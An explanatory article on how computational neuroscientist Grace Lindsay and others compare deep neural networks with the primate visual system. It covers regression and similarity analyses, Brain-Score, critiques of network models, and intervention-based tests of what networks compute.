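# Grace Lindsay on comparing deep networks with brains

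## How researchers compare neural networks with brains

Grace Lindsay is a computational neuroscientist and an assistant professor of psychology and data science at New York University. Her laboratory uses artificial neural networks as models of the brain. These networks are programs made of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, until the network performs a task, such as naming the object in a photograph. According to her profile in The Transmitter, Lindsay earned a doctorate at Columbia University, held a research fellowship at University College London and wrote *Models of the Mind* (2021), a book on what physics, engineering and mathematics have contributed to neuroscience. Her main papers on networks and brains are the review *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience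 on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) and *Grounding Neuroscience in Behavioral Changes using Artificial Neural Networks* (2023), in which she uses networks to test whether a change in neural activity could cause an observed change in behaviour.

Experiments that measure how closely networks resemble brains inform debates about what makes a network a good model of the brain and whether progress in AI depends on neuroscience. Most of these experiments concern the ventral stream, the chain of visual brain areas that supports object recognition. Signals from the eye reach V1 first, then V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Many V1 neurons respond to an edge at one place in the visual field. IT neurons respond to far more complex features, and together they carry enough information to identify an object's category even when its position, size or angle changes.

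### How a convolutional network works

The networks in these comparisons are mostly convolutional neural networks (CNNs), an image-processing design that grew partly out of studies of cat vision. In each layer, a CNN applies the same set of filters, which are small grids of weights, at every location. At each location, the program multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel beneath it, adds up the products and sets any negative total to zero.

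Suppose a three-by-three filter has 1 in each cell of the left column, 0 in the middle column and −1 in the right. Over a patch of uniform grey, the products of the filter values and pixel brightnesses cancel, so the total is 0. Over a patch whose left column is white (brightness 1) and whose right column is black (brightness 0), the total is 3. The filter therefore responds to vertical edges with the bright side on the left. The totals from one filter form a grid called a feature map, and a layer has one feature map per filter.

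Next, in a step called pooling, the program divides each feature map into small neighbourhoods and keeps only the largest value in each. This shrinks the map and makes the response depend less on exactly where the edge lies. The next layer's filters run over these pooled maps, so they respond to combinations of edges, and filters in later layers respond to parts of objects. In the last few layers, each unit connects to every unit in the previous layer, and the final layer has one unit for each category.

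A CNN learns its filters through training. In supervised training, the program processes an image, compares its output with the correct label, and uses an algorithm called backpropagation to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error and repeats the process with more images. A small CNN learned to classify handwritten digits this way in 1989. The method became popular in 2012, when AlexNet, an eight-layer CNN, far outperformed earlier programs on ImageNet, a test with more than a million photographs and a thousand categories.

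In the 2020 review, Lindsay treats each stack of filtering, thresholding and pooling as an approximation of one visual area, usually V1, V2, V4 or IT. Like those areas, the stacks preserve the spatial layout of the image, and units in later stacks respond to larger regions and more complicated features. Engineers built in these resemblances, so Lindsay also looks for matches that nobody designed. One such match gives some support to the pairing of layers with areas. Several studies found that later layers best predict activity in higher areas, in monkeys and in human brain scans, and with video as well as still images. The correspondence may break down in very deep networks, which have many more layers than the ventral stream has areas.

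### Predicting the responses of neurons

Neural predictivity is how well a weighted combination of a network's units predicts recorded brain responses to stimuli that played no part in the fitting. To measure it, an experimenter shows an animal a set of images and records how strongly a neuron fires for each. The experimenter then runs the same images through the network and notes the activity of every unit in one layer. On some of the images, a linear regression estimates the weights that best convert the units' activity into the neuron's responses:

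y = Xw + ε

Here y is the list of the neuron's responses, one per image. X is a table of unit activity, with a row for each image and a column for each unit. The regression weights are w, and ε is the noise in the recording. The network's own weights stay fixed.

The experimenter next uses w to predict the neuron's responses to the held-out images and correlates the predictions with the recordings:

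r = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

In this formula, yᵢ is the recorded response to held-out image i, pᵢ is the predicted response, and ȳ and p̄ are their averages. Testing on held-out images is essential because a layer may have more units than the experiment has images, and a regression with that many weights can reproduce almost any responses it was fitted to.

Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of r = 1, because a neuron responds a little differently each time the same image appears. Researchers estimate this noise from repeated presentations and correct for it. If noise accounts for 20% of a neuron's variance, a model that explains 40% of the total has explained half of the explainable variance.

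The best-known early result with this method came from Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. Neuroscientists could already model V1 accurately, but they predicted responses in V4 and IT poorly. The team recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 in two macaques while the monkeys viewed 5,760 images for a tenth of a second each. The images showed realistic 3D objects from eight categories, including animals, chairs, faces and planes. The objects varied widely in position, size and angle, and appeared against random, unrelated natural scenes.

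To test whether networks that recognise objects better also predict IT better, the team generated thousands of small CNNs. Among 2,016 networks with randomly drawn settings, accuracy at categorising the images correlated with IT predictivity at 0.55. Among 2,043 networks from a search for high accuracy, the correlation rose to 0.78, although the search used no neural data.

Yamins and colleagues then built a larger, four-layer network and chose its design by how well it performed on a separate set of images with different objects and backgrounds. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best comparison model. Of the four layers, the third matched V4 best, at 51.7%, compared with 34.1% for the strongest control, a model of V2.

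Since IT neurons are partly selective for categories, any system that names categories well might predict their responses to some degree. The team tested this with a hypothetical observer with perfect access to the category labels. It predicted IT responses better than chance but significantly less well than the network did, and it explained almost nothing in V4. The network's match therefore depended on more than category knowledge. The V4 result is stronger evidence of this because V4 is much less categorical than IT. The network still left about half of the explainable variance in both areas unexplained.

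### Comparing patterns of similarity

The regression has to estimate a separate set of weights for every neuron. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed representational similarity analysis (RSA), which avoids this step. RSA compares two systems by whether the same pairs of stimuli produce similar or different responses in each.

The researcher records the pattern of responses across a population of neurons for each image, then calculates how different the patterns are for every pair of images, for instance as 1 minus their correlation. These values form a representational dissimilarity matrix. The researcher builds a second matrix from a network layer's responses to the same images, and the score is the correlation between the entries of the two matrices. This method does not require matching individual units to neurons, so it can also compare two brain regions, two people or two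 species, as Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) explain in *Representational geometry*.

An invented example with three images, of a cup, a mug and a dog, shows the arithmetic.

| Pair | Brain dissimilarity | Brain rank | Network dissimilarity | Network rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and mug | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Cup and dog | 0.9 | 3 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Mug and dog | 0.8 | 2 | 0.8 | 3 |

The cup and the mug are the most similar pair in both systems, but the cup is further from the dog in one system and the mug is further in the other. The pairs' ranks therefore differ by 0, 1 and 1. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference in rank and n is the number of pairs. With three pairs this gives 1 − 12/24, or 0.5.

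That score depends only on the order of the dissimilarities. If the network's values were 0.01, 0.98 and 0.99, its patterns for the cup and the mug would be almost identical and its pattern for the dog would be almost uncorrelated with either, but the score would still be 0.5. An ordinary Pearson correlation, which uses the sizes of the dissimilarities, gives 0.97 for the values in the table, because both systems place the dog far from the cup and the mug and disagree only slightly. Neither statistic retains the response patterns used to calculate the matrix, and two populations whose units respond to quite different features can produce the same dissimilarities.

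*Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare 37 model representations with inferior temporal cortex (IT) in humans and monkeys. The data were brain scans from humans and cell recordings from monkeys, taken as they viewed up to 96 images of isolated objects. A deep CNN trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs matched IT best, and its match to human IT improved from its earlier to its later layers. Models trained without labels did not reproduce the clear division in IT between animate and inanimate things.

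Even the last layers of the CNN fell short of the noise ceiling, the best score that the noise in the data allows. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte reached the ceiling only after they recombined the network's features to distinguish more sharply between animate and inanimate things, faces and other things, and bodies and other things. Fitting another set of weights to the brain data improved the match further. The network thus contained the information needed for an IT-like representation, but did not arrange it as IT does.

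Lindsay writes that RSA and regression have different strengths. RSA analyses a whole population at once and works with any kind of response, including behaviour. Regression analyses only one neuron or one small patch of a brain scan at a time, but it can give more weight to the features that matter for that neuron or patch.

### Brain-Score

The two 2014 studies used different images, recordings and statistics, so their results can't be ranked together. Brain-Score is a public platform that puts many networks through the same tests. It began as Martin Schrimpf's doctoral project at MIT, according to MIT Quest, the university's research programme on intelligence. Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues described the first version in a 2018 paper, *Brain-Score*.

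That version had three tests. Two measured neural predictivity, one for 88 neurons in V4 and the other for 168 in IT, using recordings from two macaques that viewed 2,560 images. The third compared the network's behaviour with that of 1,472 people. On each trial, a person saw an image for a tenth of a second and chose which of two objects it had shown. A network scored well if it tended to make mistakes on the same images, and between the same pairs of objects, as people did, so a network that made no mistakes would not get a perfect score. The overall Brain-Score was the mean of the three results.

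Schrimpf and colleagues scored dozens of networks and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have higher Brain-Scores, in line with the 2014 result. The relation weakened among networks above about 70% accuracy. Some of the most accurate networks of the time predicted human behaviour considerably worse than the older ResNet-101.

*Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2020) sets out the rules for taking part. A model must take images or video as input, consist entirely of artificial neurons, and be able to attempt the tasks given to experimental subjects. Its modelers must also commit to details such as which layer stands for V4 and how many degrees of the visual field the image covers. Each benchmark combines experimental data, a procedure for repeating the experiment on a model, and a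 measure of how well the model's results match the data. Several benchmarks can use the same recordings with different measures.

Benchmarks differ in how noisy their data are, so Brain-Score divides each raw score by an estimate of the best score the data allow. In an example from its *Benchmarks* documentation, a model that scores 0.8 receives a 1 if the estimated best score is also 0.8. The leaderboard then ranks models by their average over all benchmarks, according to the *Integrative Benchmarks* page. A model with 0.9 on one benchmark and 0.1 on another would tie with a model that has 0.5 on both, although the leaderboard also lists the separate scores.

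Brain-Score now covers dozens of neural and behavioural measurements. Its code repository has one branch for vision, in humans and other primates, and another for language, which researchers can use to test large language models against recordings from the human language system.

Schrimpf and colleagues regard the most accurate models as the leading hypotheses about how the brain performs a task. They do not require a model to be simple or easy to explain, because they see no obvious reason why an accurate account of something as complex as the brain should be.

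## What Lindsay asks of a brain model

A network can predict the responses of neurons well without working the way a brain does. Lindsay discussed this possibility in *Planes Don't Flap Their Wings*, a 2018 essay for the magazine Aeon. She compared modern networks with the digesting duck, an eighteenth-century automaton that appeared to digest grain but only released droppings its maker had hidden inside. In a passage that appears in ArtsJournal's *What Working On Artificial Intelligence Is Teaching Us About Learning*, she grants that networks do not rely on a trick like the duck's. She then turns to adversarial examples, images that programmers alter slightly to make a network fail. Changing a few pixels in a picture of a teapot can make a network label it an ostrich. People never make that mistake, so Lindsay suspects that something in the network works differently from the brain.

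Later research has narrowed the contrast. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, reported that subtle changes designed to confuse computer vision can also affect human perception. But this effect is much smaller than mistaking a teapot for an ostrich, so the difference Lindsay pointed to remains large.

*The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2023), which Lindsay co-wrote, describes an influential explanation of adversarial examples. On this view, a network learns its task from patterns in its training images that predict the correct label but that people cannot see. Those patterns may be missing from other sets of images, and a tiny change to an image can disrupt them.

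### Matches that nobody designed

In the 2020 review, Lindsay distinguishes two kinds of model. A functional model only has to produce the same outputs as the real system given the same inputs. A mechanistic model must also have parts that correspond to the system's physical parts. She treats CNNs as mechanistic models, so a CNN must both produce correct labels and have parts that match parts of the visual system.

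A match between the network and the brain can confirm the model only if engineers did not build that match in. Lindsay cites the match between later layers and higher brain areas, as well as pictures that show what a unit responds to most strongly. To make such a picture, a program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activity. Nobody specified in advance what the units would respond to, but those in the first layer respond most strongly to striped patches, much as V1 cells do, and those in later layers to parts of objects and eventually fuller features such as faces.

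Closer comparisons give mixed results. Network units resemble neurons in how sparsely they respond and how they react to the size of a stimulus, but differ in their selectivity for objects and for the angle of an edge. When researchers tested CNNs against a range of findings about human and animal perception, the networks matched roughly half. Such a count cannot show whether the model is good, because some effects may matter far more to object recognition than others.

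Lindsay considers accuracy a weak test of a brain model because training directly improves it. She finds errors more informative because a network can misclassify an image in many ways. Suppose two networks each recognise 90 of 100 dogs, but the first labels the remaining ten "wolf" and the second labels them "sofa". If people who get those images wrong also say "wolf", the first network is the better model. In one large study, several CNNs matched the way people and monkeys classified objects but could not predict their performance on individual images. Noise, blur and hidden parts usually impair CNNs more than people. CNNs also rely too much on an object's texture and too little on its shape.

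Timing affects whether such comparisons are fair. A standard CNN passes signals in only one direction, so at best it represents the first moments of vision, before signals start to loop within and between brain areas. Lindsay therefore advises experimenters to flash each image briefly and follow it with a mask, a second image that interrupts later processing.

She also counts it as a mismatch when a network outperforms people, although engineers would call that a success. In The Information Bottleneck's *Language, Cognition, and the Limits of LLMs* (2026), Tal Linzen of New York University and Google discussed a recent example, the finding that language models become worse models of human language processing as they get better at predicting the next word. His laboratory compares the models with people's eye movements and reading times. The models also need trillions of words to learn a language,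 compared with around 100 million for children.

### Missing biological detail

Artificial units leave out most of what real neurons do. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the researcher Leo Kozachkov calls artificial networks "huge simplifications", and the science historian Matthew Cobb calls the original framework behind them, by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, "complete rubbish". Lindsay accepts that CNNs lack many biological details, but she thinks this makes them abstract models, not necessarily poor ones. She thinks neuroscientists should ultimately connect abstract models with detailed ones to show how the brain's machinery could carry out a CNN's computations.

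Weight sharing, the reuse of each filter at every location, is one departure from biology. The visual system also detects edges across the whole visual field, but it cannot copy connection strengths from one place to another. Either genes ensure that the same detectors develop everywhere, or each region learns them from experience. Lindsay cites research suggesting that experience may be enough. If so, weight sharing is a shortcut to a result the brain reaches by learning, and she would like modelers to reach it without the shortcut.

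Most CNNs also break Dale's law, the rule of thumb that a neuron either excites all the cells it contacts or inhibits them all. A unit in a CNN can have positive weights to some units and negative weights to others, whereas connections between visual areas tend to come only from excitatory cells. Lindsay describes one way a brain could produce the effect of a negative weight. Suppose unit A has an activity of 3 and a weight of −2 to unit B, so it lowers B's total by 6. In a brain, A could excite a local inhibitory neuron with a weight of 2, and that neuron could subtract 6 from B's total.

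With this repair, the model also needs local inhibitory circuits, which a standard CNN lacks. Lindsay concludes that some biological details may work only in combination. So if a modeler adds one detail and sees no improvement, the detail may still matter. This complicates the strategy in the joint 2023 paper, where Doerig and colleagues propose adding details step by step to find out which ones matter.

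Few neuroscientists think the visual system learns by backpropagation in its standard form. Lindsay argues that most methods for fitting models in computational neuroscience do not imitate biological learning either, so researchers can treat backpropagation as one more way to set a model's parameters. This defends claims about what a trained network computes, but not claims about how an animal learns to do the same thing. The 2014 study by Yamins, Hong and colleagues supports her argument, because that team found its match with IT using a different optimisation procedure.

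In a November 2026 essay for The Transmitter, Marc Coutanche objects to a stronger comparison, which treats artificial networks as "model organisms." He argues that scientists should reserve the term for living things. He warns that applying it to networks could distort funding priorities, and says it disregards how much a shared evolutionary history can explain. A monkey's visual system resembles a human's partly because the two species have common ancestors. A CNN has no such link to a brain, so researchers have to establish each resemblance by experiment, as Lindsay's criteria also require.

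### What changing a network can explain

Researchers can change a network's training data, architecture or training procedure and see whether it matches the brain better. Lindsay values these comparisons because, unlike a single score, they can suggest why the brain has a particular feature.

Her review includes an example from early vision. Many cells in the retina and the next processing stage respond to a light spot with a dark surround, or the reverse, and cells that prefer edges at particular angles become dominant only in V1. An ordinary CNN often learns edge filters in its first layer. When researchers restricted the connections from the early layers, as the optic nerve does in an animal, the network developed spot detectors in the early layers and edge detectors in later ones. The order found in primates may therefore result from anatomy.

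In a second experiment, on hearing, researchers trained networks to recognise both speech and music. They found that the two tasks could share three layers before the network had to split into separate streams to do both well. Others have since used the same approach to explain why the visual system has a specialised pathway for faces. Training data matter too. For example, a network that learned to classify scenes could predict responses in the occipital place area, a brain region involved in processing scenes.

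These experiments show that a constraint or a task is enough to produce a feature in a network, but not that evolution or development produced it the same way in animals. For example, CNNs rely less on texture after training on images that keep an object's shape but vary its texture. Lindsay leaves open whether animals' robust vision also comes from varied experience or instead from built-in tendencies.

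Some of the review's empirical claims are now out of date. In 2020 Lindsay wrote that networks trained without labels did not capture neural representations as well as networks trained with them. In 2023 Doerig and colleagues reported that self-supervised networks matched neural data and animal behaviour as well as networks trained with labels, or better. Self-supervised networks take their training signal from the data, for instance by learning to respond similarly to two altered versions of the same photograph. The result removes an old objection to deep networks as brain models, that people do not need millions of labelled examples to learn to see. It also means that the failure of the unlabelled models Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte tested in 2014 does not extend to all training without labels.

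In the review, CNNs matched rodent vision far less well than primate vision. Doerig and colleagues cite later work in which self-supervised training on low-resolution images gave a better fit to the visual cortex of mice, whose eyesight is much less sharp than a primate's. Researchers have tried several remedies for the texture problem, including larger datasets and more varied training images, but in 2023 Lindsay and her co-authors still listed it as a challenge for models of human vision.

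### Whether a compact explanation exists

Even a network that passed all these tests might be too complicated to explain anything. To address this problem, *A Deep Learning Framework for Neuroscience* (2019), which Lindsay wrote with Blake Richards, Konrad Kording and many others, recommends describing a network by its architecture, the objective it is trained on and the learning rule that adjusts its weights. Under this approach, researchers don't have to say what each stage computes, because the computations emerge from those three components.

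This approach is appealing because it keeps the description short. ResNet-50, a popular CNN, has over 23 million adjustable parameters, but a programmer can specify its architecture, objective and learning rule in a few pages. A complete description is longer, though, because the result also depends on the training data. Lindsay asks whether neuroscientists must include all of ImageNet in their description of vision, or whether a limited set of image statistics could replace it. The joint 2023 paper adds the dataset as a fourth component.

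In the 2020 review, Lindsay agrees that labels such as "face detector" are far too crude to capture what a CNN computes, but she thinks a more compact account of the computations may still be possible. As evidence, she cites the "lottery ticket" method, which produces networks that perform as well as dense ones with a fraction of the weights. In another study, researchers could predict up to 95% of a model's weights from the remaining 5%.

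That evidence shows redundancy, but a redundant network can still be hard to understand. If the 5% figure held for ResNet-50, more than a million numbers would remain, and listing them would explain little more than listing all 23 million. The studies make a shorter description more plausible, but someone still has to find one that a person can understand.

The positions of 2019 and 2020 are compatible if they answer different questions. A network's architecture, objective and learning rule explain how it came to compute what it does, while a condensed account would explain what the trained network is doing. The positions conflict only if the first kind of description is supposed to be the best achievable.

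In the preprint of the neuroconnectionist paper, Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) write that there is probably no shortcut that avoids running a network step by step. They compare networks with Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to a few short rules, yet there is no general way to predict the long-run pattern without playing it out. The comparison rules out a formula for every outcome, but it leaves room for useful summaries. For example, players know without calculating each step that a five-cell shape called the glider will move diagonally across an empty board.

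The published version of the paper gives a neural example, in which researchers trained a network to mimic the output of the retina and then reduced it to a simpler model that still explained several retinal phenomena. Doerig and colleagues call this "model reduction". The example supports Lindsay's hope, but only for an early stage of vision. A summary of what happens in IT may be much harder to find.

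The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta suggested on the podcast Brain Inspired (BI 072, 2020) that the models that predict best may deliver less understanding. Schrimpf and colleagues, who built Brain-Score, see no need for a model to be simple if it is accurate. Lindsay wants accuracy but also keeps looking for a simpler description. She notes that nearly every complaint about how hard CNNs are to interpret applies equally to brains. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), she therefore proposes using artificial networks to work out what understanding a neural system should mean, since researchers can observe and alter everything in them.

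### The case against network models, and a reply

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his co-authors reject the common claim that deep networks are the best models of human vision. The article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with commentaries from other researchers and a response. Bowers and his co-authors argue that predicting responses to a fixed collection of images does not test which image features produce the good predictions, so a network could succeed by using features that the brain ignores. They also contend that networks account for almost none of the results from psychologists' experiments, which change one factor at a time to test a hypothesis. They want modelers to explain those results before competing on prediction scores.

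This is an argument about evidence, and Bowers does not oppose neural networks as such. When the host of Brain Inspired jokingly asked him why he hated them (*BI 165 Jeffrey Bowers*), he answered that many people think he does, but that it is not true.

Parts of the neuroconnectionist paper support him. Doerig and colleagues acknowledge that no single model yet accounts for the many years of experiments on human perception. They describe how ordinary CNNs fail to explain visual crowding, in which surrounding shapes make an object harder to recognise. They use the term "computational opportunism" for testing engineers' networks on brain data without a clear hypothesis, and say this no longer works because newer networks perform better on tasks but match neural data less well.

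Their defence is that critics should judge the whole line of research over time. In the preprint, Doerig and colleagues spell out the reasoning they oppose. Adversarial images fool networks but not people, so the models are false and nobody should use them to study vision. The flaw, they argue, is that a theory never makes a prediction alone. If T is the theory, A₁ to Aₙ are the other assumptions behind the prediction and O is the predicted observation, the logic runs:

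If T and A₁ and A₂ … and Aₙ, then O.

O is false.

Therefore T is false, or at least one of A₁ to Aₙ is false.

A CNN's other assumptions include the choice of training images, the one-way flow of signals and the use of labels. A failure with adversarial images shows that at least one of the model's assumptions is wrong, but it doesn't show that artificial networks are the wrong kind of model.

The alternative comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that a research programme has a core of fixed assumptions and a surrounding belt of hypotheses that scientists test and replace. For example, when planets strayed from the orbits that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and looked for an unseen planet. They gave up Newton's account of gravity only after no such repair could explain later anomalies. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its revisions yield new predictions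 that turn out to be correct, and degenerating if they do not. In brain modelling, the core is that brain science needs complex models whose computation is spread over many units and steps, and that artificial networks are a suitable language for building them. The claim that a particular CNN models the ventral stream belongs to the belt.

Doerig and colleagues judge their own programme highly progressive. After complaints that signals in the networks travelled only one way, modelers added recurrent connections, and the new networks matched the timing of brain responses better. Capsule networks, which combine a CNN with a stage that groups features into objects, succeeded on the crowding experiments that ordinary CNNs had failed. That success is incomplete by Lindsay's standard, because the parts of a mechanistic model need to correspond to parts of the brain, and Lindsay wrote in 2020 that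 it was not clear how the "capsules" relate to parts of the visual system.

The defence works well against anyone who would discard all networks over one failure. It is weaker against Bowers and his co-authors, who question what closer matches to neural data prove, because much of the progress consists of such matches. The two sides agree more than the dispute suggests. Doerig and colleagues say the variance explained by a single network is uninformative, since even random networks explain some. They ask researchers to compare networks that differ in one design choice, such as recurrence, while keeping the data, objective and learning rule the same. Such comparisons isolate a cause inside the model, whereas the experiments that Bowers and his co-authors want would show which property of the image matters, and a network could pass one kind of test and fail the other.

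A model's new predictions are harder to dismiss than an improved fit to data. One team used the late layers of a trained network to define a map of object features, then tested it on neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. The map accounted for the known regions, including those that respond to faces. It also predicted what neurons would respond to most strongly in a part of this cortex that nobody had been able to characterise.

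## What similarity scores miss and how interventions test a model

A network's similarity score can rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with how the network or the brain performs a task. Experiments on artificial networks have identified some of these reasons.

### Why a good match can mislead

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, asked how closely networks resemble one another after learning the same task. They used recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next:

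hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here hₜ is the activity of the network's units at step t, xₜ is the input, and F depends on the architecture and the weights. The team combined four architectures, two activation functions (the rule that turns a unit's total input into its output), three network sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. They trained each of these 96 designs from 30 random starting points, which gave 2,880 networks per task. In one task, the network had to remember the latest value, +1 or −1, on each of three inputs. In another, it had to produce a wave of a requested frequency, and in the third, it had to add up one noisy signal while ignoring another.

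The researchers compared networks using a measure called SVCCA. They gave two networks the same inputs, discarded the weakest patterns of variation in their activity, and found weighted combinations of units in one network that correlated as strongly as possible with combinations in the other. The distance between the networks was 1 minus the average correlation, so correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 would give a distance of 0.3. By this measure, networks clustered by architecture and activation function. On the signal-adding task, a trained network could even be closer to an untrained one than to another trained network with a different activation function. An untrained network cannot do the task, so the measure reflected a design detail more than a shared ability to do it.

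The team also compared the networks' fixed points, which are states a network stays in while its input is constant. A typical network for the memory task had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three remembered values. Less stable points between them steered the activity towards the right memory. The researchers nudged each network away from each fixed point 100 times and mapped where it went. These maps were much more alike across designs than the SVCCA results suggested, although on the signal-adding task they still differed by activation function. The method requires networks to have the same number of fixed points.

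Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared networks with each other on simple tasks, and did not test Brain-Score or the standard form of RSA. They point out that sensitivity to architecture can be useful. If a property differs between architectures, a network that matches a brain circuit on that property may reveal something about the circuit's design. The match does not prove that the two perform the same computation.

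Lindsay cites this study in her 2022 proposal for testing neuroscience's tools, writing that it calls into question how useful representational similarity analyses are for understanding mechanisms. She still accepts some comparisons with brain data, since in the same paper she cites networks' success at predicting neural activity as a reason to expect that tools for studying brains will also work on networks.

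A second problem is that a unit's responses may not reveal what it contributes. In *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance in a large-scale visual system* (2018), Lindsay and Miller examined VGG-16, a CNN with 13 convolutional layers. They calculated two values for each feature map and each of 20 object categories. The tuning value measures how much the map's response to the category differs from its average response. The gradient value measures how changing the map's activity would affect the network's tendency to choose that category.

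The average correlation between the two values was only about 0.2 in early layers and 0.5 in late ones. They would agree more closely if strong responses showed what a unit was for. The correlations were better than chance, but a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variance. Even in the last four layers, some maps that strongly preferred a category had gradient values near or below zero. A negative value means that more activity makes the network less likely to choose the category.

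For example, a feature map that responds to pointed ears might respond more to dogs than to most objects, while later layers treat pointed ears mainly as evidence for "wolf". Increasing the map's activity would then make the network less likely to answer "dog". A network could therefore match neurons' responses closely even if its units affected decisions differently than the neurons do. However, the study measured single feature maps, so it does not show how often comparisons of whole populations would mislead in this way.

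A match in behaviour can also fail to identify the mechanism behind it. Lindsay, Mrsic-Flogel and Sahani (2023), in *Bio-inspired neural networks implement different recurrent visual processing strategies than task-trained ones*, added four kinds of recurrent connection to a CNN. Two kinds were lateral, linking units within a layer, and two were feedback, running from later layers to earlier ones. All four could improve the recognition of degraded images. In her 2023 paper on behavioural change, Lindsay writes that they all captured trends in how human recognition develops over time, but through different internal dynamics, so performance alone could not identify the kind of recurrence the brain uses. An analysis of brain scans tentatively supported predictive feedback, in which later stages send predictions to earlier ones. The comparison with brain data was useful because the researchers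 had already built models of rival mechanisms to test against it.

### Experimentally validated understanding

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay proposes judging an analysis method by whether it leads to successful interventions. She quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". A researcher applies the method to a network's activity, forms a hypothesis about how the network works, and then changes the network to test it. If the predicted effect occurs, the method has produced what Lindsay calls experimentally validated understanding, and if not, it has produced a believable but wrong story.

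The understanding Lindsay has in mind is roughly at the algorithmic level, which describes the steps by which a system represents and transforms information, but not the physical details. One example is the idea that the ventral stream "untangles" objects. In early areas, the activity patterns for different views of a cup are mixed with the patterns for other objects. Each later area separates the cup's patterns further from the others.

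Lindsay grades the outcome of a test on four levels:

1. The analysis gives no result, or one that nobody can interpret.
2. The result offers some intuition but is too vague to act on.
3. The result is clear enough to guide a new experiment.
4. The result guides an experiment, and the experiment confirms it.

She illustrates the procedure by testing demixed principal component analysis on a network that classifies handwritten digits in images with different types of added noise. Ordinary principal component analysis reduces the activity of many units to a few patterns, called components, that account for most of the variation. The demixed version looks for components that each relate to one aspect of the task, in this case the digit or the type of noise.

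Invented numbers for a layer of two units show the idea. Suppose the analysis finds a digit component in which both units become more active together, (1, 1), and a noise component in which one becomes more active as the other becomes less so, (1, −1). A noisy image of a 3 produces the activity (7, 1), which splits as follows:

(7, 1) = 4 × (1, 1) + 3 × (1, −1)

The experimenter subtracts the noise component and passes the remaining activity, (4, 4), to the next layer. If the noise component carries information only about noise, the network should now classify digits more accurately. A rise in accuracy would put the analysis at the fourth level. If the components had stayed mixed, the analysis would have been inconclusive.

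The components could also separate cleanly without accuracy rising. The analysis would then have found a real pattern in the activity, but the interpretation of how the network uses it would be wrong. For instance, later layers might use information about the type of noise to interpret the digit. A rise in accuracy would be more convincing if removing an unrelated component of the same size did not also raise it.

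Lindsay wants researchers to choose many tools and networks in advance, test the tools on the networks, and report every outcome in a grid, including the failures. The paper's sample grid illustrates the format and contains no experimental results.

Developers usually check a new method on artificial data whose structure they already know. Lindsay sees an advantage in testing it on networks that nobody yet understands. A researcher who knows the answer may steer the analysis towards it, and simple artificial data may contain only the kinds of mechanism people already expect. Without a known answer, researchers can check the method's findings by intervening on the network.

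Lindsay argues that a good tool should be informative about both brains and networks, despite the objection that brains are products of evolution and development whereas programmers train networks by backpropagation. The tool should work even if an animal and a network solve a task differently, just as it should for two animals of different species. However, the network's activity must meet the tool's assumptions. For example, methods for studying how neurons share random variation don't suit most artificial networks, which respond identically each time they receive the same image. Lindsay treats the effect of other differences, such as how the system learned, as a question for experiments. A tool's success on networks is therefore a reason to try it on brains, but does not guarantee that it will work there.

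### Explaining changes in behaviour

In *Grounding Neuroscience in Behavioral Changes using Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay applies interventions to cases where the same individual responds differently to the same stimulus, for instance after learning or while paying attention. Neuroscientists can find changes in neural activity that accompany the new behaviour, but often cannot manipulate the neurons precisely enough to tell which changes cause it. Lindsay suggests building a suspected change into a network and checking whether the network's behaviour changes in the same way. Researchers can also start with a network that reproduces the behaviour and search it for possible causes.

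With this approach, Lindsay wants to capture trends in performance and describe the neural changes that produce them. She does not necessarily aim for exact quantitative matches to neural activity or behaviour. She thinks such results could be easier to interpret and apply across datasets and brain regions.

Attention is one of Lindsay's examples. When an animal attends to something, neurons that prefer it often respond more strongly, which neuroscientists call an increase in gain. She reviews two CNN studies in which gain changes like those seen in spatial attention improved performance on visual tasks. One of them also examined changes in receptive fields, the regions of the visual field to which neurons respond. In that study, gain changes alone were "both necessary and sufficient" to explain the improvement.

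The 2018 study by Lindsay and Miller shows how such a test works, using attention to an object category. Their network had to detect a category in two overlaid photographs or in a grid of four. Without attention it was right 64.4% of the time on overlaid images and 55.6% on grids, where guessing would give 50%. To imitate attention, they multiplied each feature map's response by:

1 + βf

Here f is the map's tuning value for the attended category and β is the strength of attention. If β is 0.75 and f is 0.38, the average size of the tuning values, the response rises by 28.5%. If f is −0.38, it falls by 28.5%. Attention at the last convolutional layer raised accuracy by 18.8 percentage points on overlaid images and 22.8 on grids. Reversing the signs of the tuning values made performance worse, and a general change in activity did not produce the improvement.

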